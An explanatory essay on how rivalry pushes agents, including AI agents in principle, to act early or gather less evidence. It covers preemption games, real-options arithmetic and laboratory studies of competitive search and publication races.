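# Competitive pressure between AI agents and the quality of high-stakes decisions

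## What rushing means, and what waiting is worth

When several agents want an opportunity that only the first to act can have, each has a reason to act before it is ready. Taking an opportunity before a rival can is called preemption. Economists have studied it for decades, mostly in firms that must choose when to build a plant or adopt a technology. It can also arise between AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and can act through tools, software or markets. The question is whether an agent takes irreversible steps too soon when it expects a rival to move first. By the usual standard, an agent is rushing if it acts earlier, or on less evidence, than it would with no rival.

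People often act too early even when nobody is competing with them. In *Learning to wait*, Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2009) had people decide, without rivals, when to pay a fixed cost for an irreversible investment whose value moved at random. They invested close to the best moment when waiting was worth little, but too early when it was worth more, and in that case they approached the optimum only by the last block of 20 periods. Someone who acts early against a rival may therefore just be impatient.

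### What an agent gives up by acting now

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would mean losing about as much as was at stake. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a steel plant. The owner can sell it only to another steel company, which will also have little use for it if demand for steel has fallen.

Pindyck also puts a number on the value of waiting, which is what an agent gains by keeping an irreversible choice open while it learns more. A firm can spend $800 on a factory that will make one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. At 10 percent interest the factory is worth $1,100 on average, so building now yields $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises yields about $386 in today's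 money. The firm loses a year of sales by waiting, but it avoids building a factory that would lose money, which leaves it $86 better off on average.

The same arithmetic gives the firm's action threshold, the point at which it should stop waiting and act. If the firm can wait, it should build now only if the factory costs less than $642. If it had to choose between building now and never building, it should build at any cost below $1,100.

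First-mover advantage is how much more one gains by acting first than by acting second. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured it among structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins and compete to publish them. They found 1,611 races in which separate teams had completed the same structure before either saw the other's. Publishing first brought a real advantage, but the races were far from winner-take-all. The losing paper drew 21 percent fewer citations than the winning one, which left the winner with 56 percent of the pair's total.

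Moving first isn't always an advantage. *Quick or Persistent?* (Steg and Thijssen, 2015) describes two coffee shops that run the same franchise in one town. Either shop could pay to switch to a different franchise. If one does, both stop competing and both profit, but only the shop that switches pays for refurbishing. Each would rather the other switched, so rivalry can delay the change. Rivalry pushes agents to act early only when the first mover does better. Even then, players still delay in the timing games that *Clock Games* (Brunnermeier and Morgan, 2008) analyzes, but they wait less because each wants to get out just before the others.

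An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing its own while the others keep theirs. Everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the left, because a driver who switched sides alone would probably crash. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it.

Decision quality is how close a choice comes to the best one available to an agent that could take the time to learn. By this standard, an agent that skips its checks and gets lucky has still decided badly. People find it hard to ignore luck when they judge decisions. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 students read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from the operation. His physician went ahead. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students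 gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had known the same things in both versions.

Slowness can also be a fault. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) lists practicality as one mark of a good decision, and warns that an otherwise perfect choice can be a disaster if it comes at the wrong time. An agent that has to hurry may be doing the best it can, but its choice is still worse than the one it would have made with time to learn, and the rivalry is responsible for that loss in quality.

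### Three ways a rival can lower the quality of a choice

**A lower threshold on the same evidence.** Suppose the widget factory costs $1,000. Building now yields $100 and waiting a year yields about $295, so a firm with no competitors should wait. But suppose the market has room for only one firm and a competitor is certain to enter next year. The firm can no longer get the $295 by waiting, so it should build today for the $100. It has learned nothing new about widget prices, but it now accepts a weaker case for building. People in the laboratory respond the same way. In *Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2010), several investors competed for one irreversible opportunity, with the whole payoff going to the first to take it, and competition drastically lowered the value at which they invested.

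An agent may also gather less evidence before deciding whether to act. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. They randomly told some that a rival team was very unlikely to be doing the same work, and others that one almost certainly was. The first group planned to spend 17 months finishing the project, and the second planned to spend 11. The second group also planned slightly fewer checks. Its score on an index of six precautions was 3.4 percent lower, and the drop was between 5 and 10 percent for the most important precautions, which were repeating the main experiment and running further ones.

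Those are stated intentions, but evidence from the field's public archive of protein structures is consistent with them. Hill and Stein compared the projects that looked most promising in advance, which attract more competitors, with the least promising. Scientists finished the promising ones more than two months faster, but the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The link between promise and poor quality was weaker among publicly funded groups that care less about publishing first. This suggests that racing causes at least part of the drop in quality, though important proteins might also be harder to solve. Poor structures are expensive to improve, since a better one usually takes an entirely new experiment, and replicating a typical one costs about $120,000.

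**An agent may rush because it is mistaken about its rival.** Its threshold and checks may both suit the situation it thinks it is in. Hill and Stein, who study scooping in science, surveyed 822 structural biologists about a finished project awaiting publication. On average, the biologists put the chance that a rival would publish first at 27 percent. In the archive data, the rate was 3 percent, or 8 percent for the cases most like the one in the survey. The biologists also expected the loser of a race to get 59 percent fewer citations than the winner, but the observed gap was 21 percent. The survey does not show that these fears made anyone hurry, but overestimating both the chance of losing and the citations lost gives scientists more reason to hurry than the facts justify.

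### Two agents and a free test

We can use a small example to calculate when rushing is worthwhile. An action gains 10 with probability 0.6 and loses 12 otherwise. A free test predicts the outcome without error but takes one day.

An agent with no rival does better by waiting. Acting today has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2. Waiting for the test, and acting only if the result is good, has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. Waiting therefore adds 4.8, the expected loss that the test lets the agent avoid.

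Now suppose a second agent has the same opportunity and the same test. Only the first to move gets to act, and it takes the whole gain or loss. If both move on the same day, one is chosen at random to act and the other gets nothing.

If both agents wait, they both see the result. With probability 0.6 it is good, both move, and each wins the draw half the time, so each expects 0.6 × ½ × 10 = 3. If only one rushes, it gets the untested action to itself, worth 1.2, and the other gets nothing. If both rush, each has a half chance of getting the untested action, so each expects 0.6.

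| Expected payoff to an agent | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent waits | 3 | 0 |
| Agent rushes | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival rushes. Waiting is worth 3(1 − *p*). Rushing is worth 1.2(1 − *p*) + 0.6*p*, or 1.2 − 0.6*p*. Rushing pays more when 1.2 − 0.6*p* > 3 − 3*p*, which simplifies to *p* > 0.75. So an agent should rush if it thinks its rival is more than 75 percent likely to rush.

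It is therefore an equilibrium for both agents to wait, and also for both to rush. If its rival is sure to wait, an agent gets 3 by waiting and 1.2 by rushing. If its rival is sure to rush, it gets nothing by waiting and 0.6 by rushing. *Strategic Irreversible Investment* (2024) credits the economists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole with noticing in 1985 that a preemptive equilibrium can exist alongside one in which both firms invest late and together. Two agents that wait share an expected 6, while two that rush share 1.2, an example of the point in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (2015) that mutual preemption destroys value.

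Whether an agent rushes or waits depends on what it believes about its rival and what it thinks the rival believes. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games*, observe that a player may be willing to wait only because it sees no risk of the rival moving first, and that it may see no risk only because it thinks the rival sees none. Without that assurance, two agents that would both rather wait can end up rushing. One may rush because it thinks the other expects it to, even if it doesn't think the other is reckless.

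The 75 percent line also separates haste that is a best reply from haste that is a mistake. Suppose the rival rushes 90 percent of the time. Rushing is then worth 0.66 and waiting 0.3, so the agent is right to skip the test. Better reasoning would not help it; only a change in the rival's behavior or in the payoffs would. Now suppose the rival rushes 10 percent of the time, but the agent believes it is 90. The agent rushes and earns 1.14 on average, when waiting would have earned 2.7. Accurate information about the rival would fix this. The agent could get that information by noticing how seldom anyone contests the draw, but it may never look, because it expected 0.66 and is doing better than that.

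A deadline can produce the same behavior without a rival. Pindyck mentions an expiring patent or mineral lease alongside a competitor's entry as reasons why a firm may be unable to wait. If the example had no rival but the opportunity vanished overnight with probability *d*, acting now would be worth 1.2 and waiting would be worth 6(1 − *d*), so the agent should act untested once *d* passes 0.8. To an observer, this looks just like fear of a rival. But a lease runs out on the same date whatever its holder expects, whereas a rival's haste depends partly on the haste it expects from others. A credible mutual promise to wait would end the pressure to preempt a rival, but the lease would still expire. An experiment meant to show that rivalry causes haste therefore needs a comparison in which the opportunity is just as likely to disappear but no competitor takes it.

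These results depend on the size of the loss. If the loss is *X* instead of 12, the untested action is worth 6 − 0.4*X*, which reaches zero at *X* = 15. Above 15, an agent that rushes expects to lose whether or not its rival rushes too, while an agent that waits never expects less than zero, so the hasty equilibrium disappears and only the patient one remains.

If the loss is below 7.5, however, the untested action is worth more than the 3 an agent would get by waiting, so it should rush even against a rival that is certain to wait. The only equilibrium is then for both agents to rush, though both would be better off waiting. With a loss of 5, for example, each gets 2 if both rush and 3 if both wait.

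So in this example, agents have the least reason to rush the most dangerous actions, provided they estimate the danger correctly and whoever acts bears the loss alone. If both agents bore the loss no matter which of them acted, rushing would again be the equilibrium.

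## Preemption games: when rivals make each other act early

In the free-test example, each agent could act only today or tomorrow. When agents can act at any moment, each can plan to move just before the other, so the first move can come much earlier. Economists call this a preemption game. In the classic analysis, *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) studied when two firms would adopt a technology that gets cheaper over time.

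### How two firms undercut each other

In a numerical example from *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty*, scaled up here, a technology costs 100 at first and its price falls by 8 percent a year. The interest rate is 2 percent, and adoption is irreversible. A firm earns 3 a year from the technology if it is the only one to have it. If two firms have it, each earns 1.2 a year, and a firm without it earns nothing.

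The follower, the firm that adopts second, saves 10 percent of the price for each year it waits (8 from the falling price and 2 in interest) and gives up 1.2 in profit. It should therefore buy when the price falls to 12, in year 26.5. Following is worth 28.3 in year 0 money, whatever date the leader chose.

The leader earns 3 a year until the follower arrives. If it could choose its date without the risk of a rival buying first, it would buy when 10 percent of the price equaled 3, which happens in year 15, at a price of 30. Leading would then be worth 35.8. A firm with no rival would also buy in year 15, so year 15 is the benchmark for any rushing.

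A firm with a rival can't safely wait until year 15 to buy. If firm A plans to wait that long, firm B can either follow and get 28.3 or buy a day before A and get almost 35.8. B therefore plans to buy a day earlier, which gives A a reason to buy a day before that. Leading is still worth 33.1 in year 10, so the undercutting continues. In year 5 it would be worth only 22.1, and each firm would rather let the other go first. Leading and following are worth the same in year 7.2, so neither firm has a reason to undercut the other at that point.

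| | Leader buys in year | Price it pays | Value of leading | Value of following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one firm may go first | 15 | 30 | 35.8 | 28.3 |
| Either firm may go first | 7.2 | 56 | 28.3 | 28.3 |

Fudenberg and Tirole call this rent equalization. The leader has the technology to itself for 19 years, but it pays 56 for something it could have had for 30, and the extra cost cancels out its gain from being first. The follower gains nothing from the leader's early purchase. Together the two firms lose 7.5, though customers might benefit from getting the technology sooner.

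The undercutting works only because the first purchase makes the other firm wait. In earlier work by the economist Jennifer Reinganum, each firm fixes its date in advance, so preemption does not occur. A firm that moved its purchase up to year 14.9 would gain almost nothing, because its rival would still buy in year 15 and the two would split the market from then on.

The firms might also both buy at once, which in year 7.2 would leave each with 3.3 instead of 28.3. Fudenberg and Tirole avoided this by giving the firms a richer set of strategies, under which exactly one of them buys when the values meet. Riedel and Steg (2014), in *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games*, point out that other models often use something like a coin toss to decide who moves first, even though the risk of moving simultaneously is one of the main features of such situations. Real rivals have no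 guarantee of avoiding a simultaneous purchase. Fudenberg and Tirole also showed that rent equalization, a result about two firms, does not hold in general for larger groups.

### When the value of the opportunity moves at random

In those examples everyone knows how the price will fall. Usually the value of an opportunity is uncertain, which gives agents another reason to wait. Anderson and colleagues open their 2010 article with El Mutún, a huge iron ore deposit in a remote part of Bolivia. Bolivia opened it to private investors in the 1980s, but developing it would have been so expensive that nobody took it for two decades. In late 2005, with commodity prices rising, the Brazilian company EBX took it ahead of rivals based in China and India.

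The formulas and laboratory figures that follow come from the working paper that Anderson and colleagues circulated in 2008. In their model, the value *V* of an opportunity drifts upward while moving at random, and an investor can pay a cost *C* at any time to receive *V*. An investor with no rivals should wait until

*V* = (1 + *w*)*C*.

The premium *w* measures how much waiting is worth. It equals 1/(*β* − 1), where

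*β* = ½ − *α*/*σ*² + √[(*α*/*σ*² − ½)² + 2*ρ*/*σ*²].

Here *α* is the average growth rate of the value, *σ* is its volatility, and *ρ* is the rate at which delay reduces the payoff, for instance because the opportunity may vanish. Higher volatility raises *w*, since an investor who waits can profit if the value rises and stay out if it falls.

Now add *n* rivals. Each investor knows its own cost but not the others'. The first to invest receives *V* − *C* and the rest get nothing. Let *V*(*C*) be the value at which an investor with cost *C* acts, and *V*′ the slope of that function. Let *H*(*C*) be the probability that a rival's cost is below *C*, and *h*(*C*) the corresponding density. In equilibrium,

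*V*′/(*V* − *C*) = *βV*′/*V* + *nh*(*C*)/[1 − *H*(*C*)].

The terms describe what changes if an investor holds out for slightly more, as if its cost were slightly higher than it is. The left side is the proportional increase in its profit if it still gets the opportunity. The first term on the right is the proportional loss from the extra delay, including the risk that the opportunity expires. The last term is the risk that a rival moves first because its cost lies between the investor's actual cost and the slightly higher one. At the best threshold, the gain equals the sum of the two losses. Without rivals, the last term disappears and the condition reduces to the lone investor's rule.

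Suppose costs are equally likely to lie anywhere between 50 and 80, and an investor's own cost is 60. Alone, it should wait for a value of 108 if *w* is 0.8, or 90 if *w* is 0.5. With rivals it should never wait for more than

(*nC* + 80)/(*n* + 1),

which is 66.7 when there are two of them. The margin it holds out for drops from 48 or 30 to less than 7. One rival is enough to bring the ceiling down to 70, and nine would bring it down to 62.

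That ceiling reflects the cost of the investor's closest competitor. If both rivals have costs above 60, the lower of their costs will be 66.7 on average. The investor waits until about the point where that competitor could start to make money, much as a bidder in a sealed auction offers just enough to beat the next bidder.

It also shows why volatility hardly matters when there are rivals. Volatility affects the threshold only through *β*, which does not appear in the ceiling, and no one invests when the value is below their cost. An investor with a cost of 60 therefore acts at a value between 60 and 66.7 at any level of volatility, and solving the equilibrium condition gives about 66 for both values of *w*. High volatility makes waiting attractive because the value might rise very high, but an investor with two rivals will have lost the opportunity by then.

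### What people did in the laboratory

Anderson and colleagues tested these predictions on 72 students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Each student watched a line showing the value of an opportunity. It started at 50 and moved up or down by 3 percent five times a second, until the opportunity expired at a random moment. The students had private costs between 50 and 80, and could invest whenever the value was above their cost. They played 10 periods alone, then 25 in groups of three that changed every period, then another 10 alone. The group periods produced 600 three-investor markets. Students did not learn whether a rival had already invested until the period was over, so the researchers could also see when the losers would have invested.

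Half of the students played with settings that made *w* about 0.8, and half with settings that made it about 0.5. When playing alone, students invested at a median value of about 87 in the high-*w* group and about 80 in the low-*w* group. In groups of three, the median was 66 or 67 for both. These estimates allow for periods that ended before a student invested. The investor with the lowest cost invested first roughly 80 percent of the time, and the one with the highest cost less than 5 percent.

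The main predictions therefore held up. Rivals made people act much sooner, and differences that had mattered to lone investors stopped mattering. The 2010 article by Anderson and colleagues reaches the same conclusions. The two settings differed in the chance of an upward step and the chance of expiry, but not in volatility, since the steps were 3 percent in both. The theory implies that volatility should matter just as little, because all these factors work through *β*, but the experiment did not test this directly.

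Two of the predictions failed, at least in part. Investors were predicted to accept a margin about $1 smaller for every $3 of extra cost, but in the raw data the margin was about the same whatever the cost. The predicted pattern appeared only when the researchers gave more weight to the choices with more money at stake, and even then the evidence was weak. The students may have been adding a fixed margin to their cost. That was a sensible shortcut, because in simulations the best fixed margin earned within a cent per period of the equilibrium strategy.

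The students' behavior also changed over time, although it should have been stable. Their average margins began at 7.1 and 7.8 in the two settings, almost exactly the equilibrium for people who use a fixed margin, then shrank by about 0.1 and 0.2 per period. The best fixed margin against the rivals they faced was 7.5, so the students ended up acting too early. Practice made them less patient, whereas it had made the lone investors in *Learning to wait* more patient. The mistake cost them little, and average earnings stayed close to the equilibrium level.

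Some of the early investment was due to impatience rather than rivals. In theory, an investor with the average cost of 65 and no rivals should have waited until the investment's value reached 97.5 or 117, and students investing alone mostly acted well before the theoretical optimum. Rivalry accounts for the further drop to 66 or 67. But the experiment had no condition in which the opportunity disappeared equally often without a competitor taking it, so it does not show whether people would respond less to the same risk from an impersonal source.

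The students had an easier problem than most agents in a race. The software blocked investments below cost, so haste reduced the profit they could make but could not cause a loss. They also had nothing to investigate, because the screen showed the project's current value. Everyone saw the same value, so investing first was a sign of low cost, not of having overestimated the project.

### When rivals wait together

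The patient equilibrium that Fudenberg and Tirole noticed, in which both firms adopt late, exists when the gain from leading rather than waiting together is small enough. In a second numerical example from *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty*, each firm now earns 0.6 a year before anyone adopts, and a sole adopter earns 2.2 instead of 3. A firm can get at most 41.0 by leading, but each gets 41.9 if both wait and adopt together in year 35, so neither wants to adopt earlier.

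A firm whose rival could never adopt would adopt in year 23. If the rival can adopt, the two may wait 12 years longer for a lower price, because adopting together raises each firm's profit by only 0.6 a year. But early adoption is still an equilibrium. If each firm expects the other to move first, one of them adopts in year 13 and each ends up with a payoff of 35.2.

The same thing can happen under uncertainty. In *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, Weeds (2000) considers two firms that can each start research toward the same patent, whose value changes randomly over time. Once a firm starts, the time it takes to make the discovery is also random. The first firm to make the discovery gets the patent, and the other gets nothing.

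Starting first gives a firm a period in which only it can make the discovery. But it also makes waiting riskier for its rival, which then has less reason to delay once it finds the project worthwhile. A firm that expects this response may prefer not to start the race. Weeds compares the firms to long-distance runners who stay in a pack at a moderate pace until someone breaks away near the end.

If the value of leading never exceeds the value of waiting together, both firms can hold off until the patent is worth more than a lone firm would have required. How much more depends on the rate of discovery *h*, the interest rate *r* and the expected growth *μ* of the patent's value. The lone firm's threshold is multiplied by

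(*r* + 2*h* − *μ*)/(*r* + *h* − *μ*),

which is always between 1 and 2. This is too late even for the firms themselves. If they cooperated fully, they would start one project earlier and hold the other in reserve.

In Weeds's numerical examples, joint waiting is more likely when the patent's value is more volatile, discovery is slower, or the interest rate is higher. As discovery becomes almost immediate, the first firm starts as soon as it can break even, and the value of waiting disappears. We should expect much more haste when an early start wins the prize than when it only begins a long contest.

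Joint waiting is fragile, however, because the equilibrium in which one firm rushes exists here too. Weeds sets that equilibrium aside because both firms do better by waiting. This is reasonable for firms that understand each other, but less convincing for agents that cannot rule out a hasty rival.

Volatility can matter more than it did for the students. In Weeds's model, it can determine whether firms race or wait. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* finds that when two firms can invest more than once, sufficiently volatile demand leaves only one equilibrium, in which both adopt together at the socially best date. *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?* (Mason and Weeds, 2003) finds that uncertainty can also have the opposite effect, bringing investment forward when investors want to be first but are also affected by others investing.

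### When it pays to go second

If following is worth more than leading, the incentive to undercut is reversed. Each agent wants the other to move first, and the game becomes a war of attrition, like the one between the two coffee shops. Another example is two firms in a market with room for only one. Both lose money while they stay, and the one that stays longer gets the market.

In *War of Attrition*, Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010) had people play 3,800 such contests in the laboratory. The less efficient firm usually left, and people gave up at times surprisingly close to the theory's predictions. Describing the stakes as losses rather than gains made little difference. Whether people hurry evidently depends on which position pays more, not just on having a rival, and the theory describes their timing fairly well in both kinds of contest.

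An agent may also move from one kind of game to the other as conditions change. In the technology example, following was better than leading before year 7.2, and leading was better for a long time afterward. To predict whether two AI agents will rush, a designer has to ask what each would gain by going first at that moment, since the same agents might wait if the choice came a little earlier.

### When rivals cannot see each other's progress

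Secrecy about progress weakens the pressure to act early but does not remove it. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, model two firms whose inventions improve in random jumps. Each firm sees only its own improvements. Either firm can end the race at any time by patenting what it has, and going first is always better than going second.

A firm patents once its invention is good enough, but its standard falls as time passes. Early on, the rival has probably made little progress, so waiting for another improvement carries little risk. Later, the rival has had time to make several improvements. It hasn't patented yet, so its invention must still be below its own standard, but it may now be just one improvement away. Each firm therefore becomes more afraid of losing and settles for a less valuable invention.

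When both firms can see each other's progress, the unraveling happens at once. A firm that would like to wait knows exactly when its rival is close to patenting and wants to move before then. The rival knows this and moves earlier still. Hopenhayn and Squintani show that, under some conditions on the payoffs, these firms stop on average at a stage that secretive firms would approach only after a very long race. Secrecy slows the unraveling because neither firm can tell how close the other is to patenting.

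In experiments by Brunnermeier and Morgan, players received a private signal at different times and had to decide how long to wait after it before acting. They waited less when their signals arrived closer together, and when they could see each other's moves, they followed immediately after anyone acted. In the model of Anderson and colleagues, private costs also reduce the pressure to act early. If every investor had a cost of 60 and everyone knew it, competition would push the investment threshold down to 60. Because investors don't know their rivals' costs, the threshold stays about 6 above their own cost.

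Information about rivals could reduce haste in the free-test example, but in a preemption game, two agents that can watch each other get closer to acting may hurry more than two that can't. A monitoring system that showed rival AI agents each other's progress could therefore make the race worse if they had no way to promise to wait.

Late in the race, secretive firms still patent inventions that a team pooling its information and sharing the proceeds would keep improving. They do so from the start if the quality of the winning patent doesn't affect what the loser gets. But Hopenhayn and Squintani find that a bigger prize, in the form of stronger patent rights, can slow firms down when research is expensive relative to developing the finished invention. Stronger rights raise the value of the next improvement as well as that of the invention in hand.

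## Rivalry and the search for information before a choice

The investors in the experiment by Anderson and colleagues could see what their opportunity was worth. Most agents have to find this out, and a rival can take the opportunity while they are investigating. Competition therefore affects how much an agent knows when it acts, as well as how good a deal it holds out for.

### The competitive sampling game

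Phillips, Hertwig and colleagues (2014), in *Rivals in the dark*, designed a game to measure this. A computer screen shows two urns, each holding 100 balls with numbers on them. Players learn about the urns by drawing one ball at a time, and each ball goes back after its number is shown. Draws are free. Players are paid according to the average of all the numbers in the urn they end up with, so they want the urn with the higher average. In the competitive version, two players draw at the same pace from the same pair of urns. The first to stop chooses an urn, and the other player gets the remaining one.

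The study is also part of Phillips's doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Information Search and Judgment Strategies in Solitary and Competitive Tasks* (2014). At the University of Basel, 36 students played alone and 144 played against each other, with five choices each. The median search was 18 draws for those playing alone and one draw, the minimum allowed, for those with a rival. Some of this difference follows from the rules, because the faster player ends the search for both. To account for this, the researchers paired the solitary searches in every possible way and took the shorter of each pair. The median of these shorter searches was still 11 draws, so most players with rivals had changed their behavior.

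Solitary players got the better urn 71 percent of the time. In the competitive games, the player who chose first got it 58 percent of the time and the other player got it 42 percent of the time. In one of the five choices, the two urns were worth almost the same, which probably brought all these figures closer to 50 percent.

Of the players who chose immediately after the first draw, 88 percent followed the evidence, keeping the urn if the ball was positive and switching to the other if it was negative. Players were also much more likely to stop after a positive ball (50 percent) than after a negative one (21 percent), perhaps because they disliked switching to an urn they had never drawn from.

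Stopping a search early can be the best reply to a rival. In simulations with 10,000 pairs of urns, Phillips and colleagues found that a player who drew once picked the better urn 63 percent of the time. Two draws raised this to 74 percent, five to 80 percent and nine to 85 percent. If a rival plans to draw eight times, a player who stops at seven gets the better urn 83 percent of the time, and one who stops at five gets it 80 percent of the time. A player who draws nine times gets it only 16 percent of the time, because the rival has already chosen. Searching slightly too long reduces a player's chances far more than stopping slightly too soon, so a player who is unsure when the rival will stop should stop early. If the rival is equally likely to stop anywhere between 1 and 50 draws, the best plan is to stop at six.

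Players have the same reason to undercut each other here as in the preemption games, since the best reply to eight draws is seven, the best reply to seven is six, and so on down to one. But two players who both stop at one draw do no worse on average than two who both take many draws, because between them they always end up with both urns. So the experiment shows that rivalry drastically reduces search, but it cannot show how much a group loses as a result.

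### Why short searches miss rare disasters

Short searches are most dangerous when an option is usually good and occasionally terrible. Suppose an action gains 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 300 with probability 0.05. On average it loses 5.5, so an agent should not take it. The agent doesn't know these odds, but it can look at past cases, each of which shows one outcome. The chance that *n* cases include no loss is 0.95 to the power *n*, which is 81 percent for four cases.

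| Cases examined | Chance of seeing no disaster | Average loss if the agent acts whenever it sees none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5.2 |
| 4 | 81% | 4.5 |
| 14 | 49% | 2.7 |
| 18 | 40% | 2.2 |
| 59 | 5% | 0.3 |

An agent that sees no disaster also mistakes the action for a certain gain of 10, so it would prefer this action to one that really gains 6 every time.

A very short search can be worse than tossing a coin. Phillips and colleagues show that a player who draws once, and keeps the urn only if the ball is positive, will pick the better urn more than half the time only if the better urn's chance of a gain and the worse urn's chance of a loss add up to more than 1. If the worse urn is the action above, which shows a loss 5 percent of the time, and the better urn shows a gain 60 percent of the time, the sum is 0.65 and the player picks correctly only 32.5 percent of the time.

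Phillips suggests the painkiller Vioxx as a possible real example. US regulators approved it in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 because long-term use at high doses carried a rare risk of heart attack and stroke. Phillips acknowledges that nobody knows for certain whether Merck rushed it to market.

Frey (2020) tested the effect of rare events directly in *Decisions from experience*. The study was a registered report, so Frey submitted the design and planned analysis before collecting the data. The 277 online participants played a similar game, alone or against a rival, in one of three environments. The "kind" environment had no extreme outcomes, and the better option was worth 2 points more on average. In the two "wicked" environments, the options still differed by about 2 points most of the time, but rare extreme outcomes made one of them worth 40 points more on average.

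| | Kind | Moderately wicked | Extremely wicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average draws when alone | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| Chose the better option, alone | 90% | 89% | 74% |
| Chose the better option, choosing before a rival | 83% | 74% | 62% |

Players with a rival drew about four times in every environment. They were less accurate than solitary players, by 7 percentage points in the kind environment, 15 in the moderately wicked one and 12 in the extremely wicked one. The environments differed much more in the money lost. Multiplying each drop in accuracy by the gap between the options gives an average loss to the first chooser of about 0.14 points in the kind environment, 6 in the moderately wicked one and 4.8 in the extremely wicked one. As in the earlier game, the player left with the other option gains what the first chooser loses.

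Neither solitary players nor those with rivals searched longer when rare events mattered more. Solitary players did better because 14 draws is enough to reveal many rare events, even to someone who isn't looking for them. Players with rivals lost this advantage because they stopped searching sooner.

### Do people adjust their haste sensibly?

Frey's participants may not have known that rare outcomes were important, but players did know in the experiments that Markant, Phillips and colleagues report in *To act fast or to bide time?* The researchers told them that each option had a common outcome, between −20 and 20, which came up 80 percent of the time, and a rare one, between −200 and 200, which came up 20 percent of the time. An ideal reasoner picks the better of two options 59 percent of the time after seeing one common outcome, and 81 percent of the time after seeing one rare outcome.

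The first experiment also had a better comparison group, in which players waited for a partner's decisions and saw what the partner chose, but the partner couldn't take anything from them. These players drew 5.1 times on average, compared with 2.1 times for players with a rival, so waiting doesn't explain the short searches. Players with a rival saw neither option's rare outcome in 65 percent of games, compared with 40 percent for those without one.

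Much of this haste was learned. In the first game, the faster player in each pair searched for about the same time in both groups. Over eight games, players with a rival searched less and less, while the others searched slightly more. Players were especially likely to cut their search after a game in which a rival had chosen first.

In two further experiments by Markant and colleagues, players who shared four options with one rival drew between 2.4 and 2.8 times on average, while those with two options drew between 1.5 and 1.8 times, plausibly because a player who chooses second among four options still has three left. Players also searched longer when only one of the four options was worth having than when three were, possibly because they expected rivals to need more time. The researchers compared several models of how players decide when to stop. In the model that fit best, players weigh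 the value of another draw against the risk that a rival will choose first.

So people respond to their circumstances, but within a narrow range. Even with four options, the first player to choose had seen no rare outcome in 49 percent of games. Showing players how much each choice had earned them didn't make them search longer, even when they could also see what their rival had earned. They may have noticed being beaten more easily than earning less because of a bad choice.

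People may also hurry more than a rival justifies. *Humans depart from optimal computational models of interactive decision-making during competition* (Steixner-Kumar, Rusch and colleagues, 2022) used the Tiger Problem, in which a player can listen for clues about which of two doors hides a tiger before opening one. Relative to the computed optimum, people gathered less information when competing than when cooperating. Competitors made errors that lowered their payoffs and were worse at predicting the other player, although people's performance improved with practice.

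### Haste that evolves

People bring habits from elsewhere into a laboratory, but Hintze, Phillips and Hertwig (2015), in *The Janus face of Darwinian competition*, let strategies evolve from scratch in virtual agents far simpler than language models. Each agent held one urn of known value and could draw from another of unknown value. Twenty numbers determined whether it kept drawing, stayed with its own urn or took the other. Agents with higher payoffs were more likely to have offspring, which inherited their numbers with occasional mutations. The researchers ran 100 simulations of 1,024 agents each at each of three levels of competition.

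Under weak competition, each agent chose alone and competed only in that better choosers had more offspring. Under direct competition, two agents each held an urn and could both draw from a third, which only one of them could take. Under extreme competition, there was no third urn, but each agent could draw from its rival's urn and take it, leaving the rival with the agent's original urn.

With weak competition, agents evolved to search carefully, drawing more often from an urn when its balls varied more. With direct competition, they drew less often and adjusted less to the variation. With extreme competition, they drew only once, however much the balls varied. The average payoff was 3.12 with weak competition, 3.01 with direct competition and 2.49 with extreme competition, compared with 2.5 for choosing at random.

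Hintze and colleagues conclude that moderate competition helps good judgment evolve and that too much is devastating. The agents' searching behavior supports this, but their average payoff of 2.49 under extreme competition does not. Two agents always divide the same two urns in that condition, so they would average about 2.5 however carefully they chose. They had also adapted well to their environment, where, as the researchers point out, drawing once was the best strategy. But they lost the ability to search longer when an urn was harder to judge, which would have been useful in other environments.

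Direct competition is a better test of whether rivalry wastes value, because two agents share three urns and a good search can leave the worst one behind. Agents in direct competition came close to the researchers' calculated maximum of 3.125. A rival therefore does not always ruin a search, at least when agents already have an acceptable fallback.

### Publication races in science

Scientists face a similar choice when they decide whether a result is ready to publish. Another registered report, *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019), imitated this choice with 260 students. Each student saw a grid of 25 covered tiles and could uncover them one by one before guessing whether most were yellow or blue. They gained a point if they were right and lost one if they were wrong. In the competitive version, they got nothing if a rival had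 already guessed correctly.

Competition led students to uncover 3.7 fewer tiles per grid, and their guesses were right 7 percentage points less often. Unlike in the urn games, nobody else gained from these mistakes. In a second version, students had to solve an arithmetic problem before uncovering each tile, so they could have beaten their rival by working faster. There was no evidence that they did, and they again uncovered fewer tiles, with the same drop in accuracy. In both versions, the rival was a recording of an earlier student who had played without competition. The recording could not speed up in response, so the experiment does not capture how two live rivals could push each other to search even less.

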